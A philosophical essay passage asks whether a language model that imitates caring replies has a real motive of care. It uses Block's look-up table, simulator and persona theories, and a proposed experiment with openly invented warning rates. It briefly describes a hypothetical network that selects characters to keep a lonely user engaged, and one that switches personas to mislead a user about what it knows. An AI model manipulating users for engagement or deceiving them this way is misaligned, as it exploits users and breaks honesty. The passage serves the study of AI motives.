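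Block nevertheless doubts functionalism, partly because of a thought experiment in which a crowd of tiny people run a body by copying the causal organisation of a mind. Many people feel that this system would have no experiences. William Lycan replied that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a human brain might feel the same about the brain, and Block accepts that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. The dispute matters less for motives than for feelings, because a person can act for someone's good without feeling much. If care does require feeling, even the weigher may not care.

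The claim that perfect imitation must reproduce the role is weaker. Philosophers have long used *perfect actors* to argue against the idea that pain is just a tendency to behave in certain ways, since a person with no pain and an overwhelming desire to seem in pain would behave like someone in pain. Care seems harder to fake, because Ruth would help a stranger even when nobody could ever find out, and a man who only wants to seem caring has no reason to. To match her in such cases, he would need either an unshakeable belief that someone is watching or the predictor's aim of doing what Ruth would do, whether or not anyone sees.

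The look-up table is a clearer counterexample. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Just as the brilliant chess is the grandmasters', the table's kindness belongs to the programmers who asked themselves what Ruth would say. Block adds that the table would be no more intelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing would still be too simple. The table also lacks concern, because concern has to combine with beliefs and the table's entries don't combine with anything.

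One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block allows 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences per conversation, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply for his purpose. For real networks, though, the size matters. A network with a trillion (10¹²) weights can store almost none of these conversations, so if it behaves well in new ones it must be using more general methods. A defender of the argument could therefore restrict it to systems that avoid such an explosion, much as Daniel Dennett suggested to Block for intelligence. Block's answer is that this already puts a condition on what happens inside the system.

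*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, matters to whether it is intelligent. If so, the machine may never have been a perfect imitation. Block admits he hasn't shown that it could respond exactly as a real person would, but he thinks the programmers could work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a scientific theory of her.

The restriction to buildable systems doesn't exclude the predictor, but Block also doubts that the predictor thinks. He imagines replacing its computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a manual of your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the person deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer. Block disqualifies the robot because the causal relations among its states do not mirror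 those among ours.

Whether that is true depends on how the predictor works. If it relies on a summary such as "Ruth mentions losses", little in it corresponds to Ruth's concern. But if it works out what Ruth would notice, what she would then fear for the woman, and what she would therefore say, its states occur in much the same causal order as Ruth's. It then takes a step that Ruth doesn't, from "Ruth would say this" to saying it. Because of that step, the predictor's own aim is to agree with Ruth, even though everything before it describes concern for the woman.

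So perfect imitation does not guarantee the motive. The weigher has it, a detailed predictor may contain something very like it, and the table lacks it. Anyone talking to one of the three would have to look inside to find out which it was.

### Whether internal evidence can go beyond behaviour

Yakir Levin and Itzhak Aharon argue that brain data could never settle a question about a human mind that is impossible to answer from behaviour. They accept that reverse inference, which infers mental states from brain data, may help with questions that are difficult to answer from behaviour alone. It could also answer the impossible ones if each kind of mental state were identical to a kind of brain state. But they reject this view, for reasons that they think strongly support functionalism, and they argue that under functionalism brain data cannot exceed the limits of behavioural methods. *Reverse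 Inference and Mind-Brain Identity* describes a common objection to the identity view, which is that one mental state seems to correspond to many different brain states.

The argument would also apply to networks. Nobody could recognise concern for the woman from a list of activations. If a pattern of activations counts as concern, it does so because of its effects in the network. If all those effects eventually show up in behaviour, enough behavioural tests would reveal everything that makes the pattern concern, and the look-up table would care about the woman as much as Ruth does.

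But a causal role can include more than behaviour. In the version of functionalism that Block describes, each mental state's role includes its effects on other mental states. Ruth's concern makes her reread the cost table and consider how to break the news before she speaks. Two systems can produce the same outputs but differ in these internal effects. The two XOR algorithms gave the same answer to every input but used different intermediate steps, which a researcher can observe and change.

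Philosophers disagree about which facts an interpreter may use. Chalmers contrasts two versions of *radical interpretation*, the project of working out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson's interpreter has only the facts about the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis's has all the physical facts about him, including what happens in his brain. Levin and Aharon's conclusion is plausible for a functionalist who accepts Davidson's restriction. An interpreter with Lewis's evidence could tell the weigher from the table.

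Levin and Aharon are still right that researchers can learn which inner relations make up concern only by studying agents whose behaviour they already partly understand. Internal methods therefore depend on behavioural ones, but this doesn't prevent them from distinguishing between two systems that behave alike.

### If the character cares, does the network?

A language model resembles the predictor more than the table because it has learned to continue human writing. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe such a model as a *simulator* that can play any number of characters. A character may have beliefs and goals, but they hold that the simulator has none of its own, and that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the parts.

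"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improvising performer who has not settled on a role in advance. A chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of 20 questions need not choose one. It can keep its answers consistent and name an object that fits them at the end. If the user regenerates the last reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The motive behind a kind reply could be undecided in the same way. The warning about the coffee boxes fits both a character who is worried for the woman and one who enjoys finding fault, and it may not yet be determined which of them is speaking. Researchers could look for this by regenerating the rest of the conversation many times and checking whether the same motive explains every version.

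Shanahan and colleagues wrote about purely pretrained models, and they say further training may start to break down the distinction between simulator and character. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model covers what happens after that training, and they leave open whether the network has aims of its own, in addition to the Assistant's.

Marks and colleagues discuss a possibility that shows why a caring character need not mean a caring network. Suppose developers train a network to keep users talking. The network might learn a simple mechanism, a *router*, that switches to whichever character holds the user's attention. A lonely man might then get a character who is kind to him for his own sake, but whom the router selected because that kindness keeps him talking. Marks and colleagues give a similar example for honesty. A network can deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics by switching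 from Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know, but the switch still misleads the user.

There are still good reasons to locate motives in the character. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes an exchange in which Chalmers says "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) explain that to *realise* a character is to have its mental states and not merely to act them out. They report Chalmers's view that the difference has to do with persistence. If a system never drops a character, treating it as an actor explains no more than treating it as the character. Berger and Dung add that the inner processing might still differ, and that nobody has settled how persistent a character must be.

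Jack Lindsey replied to Chalmers that a model can also continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says when he was born, and that it would be odd to say the model realises Kennedy. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that the Assistant, unlike Kennedy, fits the model's circumstances. A network that took itself for Kennedy would find that it could not phone his wife but could write in most programming languages, whereas a network that took itself for the Assistant would meet the users and files it expects. This explains why the Assistant might be more stable than other characters, but it explains less about whether the Assistant's kindness is real, because a convincing flatterer would meet the same users and files.

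The character may also be specific to a single conversation. Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. A comment on the pauldfr blog similarly treats each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires. On that view, the agent that cared about the coffee company is not the agent that advises the next user, although the same weights produced both. Firm character would then probably have to belong to the weights rather than to the agent in any one conversation.

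Some evidence suggests that the preferences belong to the network as a whole, not only to the Assistant it portrays. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message instead of writing the Assistant's reply. In the message, the user was about to flip a coin to decide between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads", which meant the probability problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured the outcome that the Assistant would like, while its pretrained version usually gave both sides about even odds. Post-training had therefore changed how the model wrote the user's words as well as the Assistant's. The network itself may have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may have affected how the network writes other characters.

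Perhaps neither has the motive. A novel can describe great kindness without having any itself, and Berger and Dung use a similar example to doubt that playing a character gives a system moral standing. But a novel doesn't respond to its reader. When a network warns one user and not another, something in it accounts for the difference, and this may be a motive in the modest sense used here even if nobody feels anything.

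If the choice of character is stable, I would expect the character's concern to better explain a kind reply. If a router is choosing characters for some further end, that end explains more. Both explanations can apply to the same reply, just as a theatre manager can act from ambition in casting a sincerely kind actor as the nurse. But Berger and Dung warn that an excellent role-player may resemble the agent it plays both internally and in behaviour, since a representation of a belief could be the system's own or the character's.

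### Becoming good by practice

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. A child who shares her sweets because her father tells her to, or because he praises her, does not yet share from generosity. With practice she may come to enjoy sharing and choose it for its own sake. She acquires the virtue by imitating it, so a motive that began as imitation can still be real, and Aristotle would not have held imitation itself against a network.

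Practicing virtuous acts does not guarantee virtue. Aristotle points out that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. What a learner takes from an act also depends on how she understands it. Marks and colleagues observe that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. A network that trainers reward for kind replies might similarly learn to attend to people's good or to play a kind character well.

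If a network did move from performing kindness to being kind during training, its replies should come to depend less on what a kind character would be expected to say and more on what would help the user. Researchers could look for this change in saved checkpoints, but they would need test cases where the expected reply differs from the helpful one.

### Separating the expected character from the user's good

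Suppose a man asks a model which flowers to buy for his flat. He says he likes lilies and has a cat, but he doesn't know that lilies can kill cats. A warning would help him, but people would also expect a good assistant to give one, so we can't tell much from the warning alone about why the model gave it.

Researchers could vary the expectation by training two copies of the model on different documents about how good assistants behave. In one set, good assistants always warn about cats when lilies come up. In the other, they discuss the flowers without mentioning pets. Both sets present the behavior as a custom and leave out its effects on users. The researchers would vary what is good for the man by giving him a goldfish instead of a cat. The table shows invented warning rates for three models.

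| Is the assistant expected to warn? | Pet | Model that follows the expected character | Model that follows the user's good | Model that follows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Cat | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Yes | Goldfish | 94% | 5% | 52% |
| No | Cat | 4% | 90% | 47% |
| No | Goldfish | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Two differences summarise the results:

effect of expectation = P(warns, expected, cat) − P(warns, not expected, cat)

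effect of his good = P(warns, not expected, cat) − P(warns, not expected, goldfish)

These figures are 91 and 1 percentage points for the model that follows the expected character, 3 and 87 for the model that follows the user's good, and 49 and 43 for the mixed model.

There is evidence that documents can change the expectation. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But the choice of language didn't affect anyone's welfare, so the experiment covers only half of the test. A model might adopt a harmless custom but reject one that would make a man lose his cat.

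Researchers would also have to check that the documents had worked, because a model that warns the man despite the custom may never have believed in it. They could have each copy predict what another assistant would say to him. The most telling result would be a model that correctly predicts that a good assistant would stay silent and then warns him itself. They should also ask each copy what would be best for the man, in case the model had come to believe from the documents that talk of pets upsets people.

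A model could be influenced by what is expected of it and still care. A kind florist may follow a shop's rule against discussing pets when the worst outcome is a chewed leaf, but break it when the cat could die. The researchers could test for this by varying the danger to the man. If the custom affects the model less as the danger grows, the man's welfare is influencing the model. If the custom keeps the model from speaking up equally at every level of danger, the model is playing a role.

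The test stops working when the model expects a character who does whatever is best for the user. Giving the man a goldfish then changes both what would help him and what the character would say. If the documents make the character keep quiet about a danger to the man's cat, the model no longer expects a character who does what is best for him. So no choice of prompts or documents can separate what the character would say from what would help the man while the model still expects this character.

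Internal evidence might still distinguish a predictor from a weigher. In a predictor, the representation of the danger to the cat would affect the reply only through a representation of what the good character would say. Researchers could change the representation of the danger, hold the representation of the character's answer fixed, and see whether the reply changed. If it did, the danger would have some more direct influence, as in the weigher. If it did not, the reply would depend on the danger only through the prediction of what the good character would say. Kind people who are unsure how to help also imagine what a good adviser would say, but they do so because they want to help. Researchers would therefore next have to find out why the model uses its prediction.

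A network might also contain no separate representation of the character's reply. It might register the danger, work out what would protect the cat, and say it. The good character would then exist only as a pattern in how the network treats people. This network would be acting for the man's good by the same steps as someone who cares about him. Calling it a perfect imitation of care would therefore identify no difference in motive, though it might identify one in feeling.
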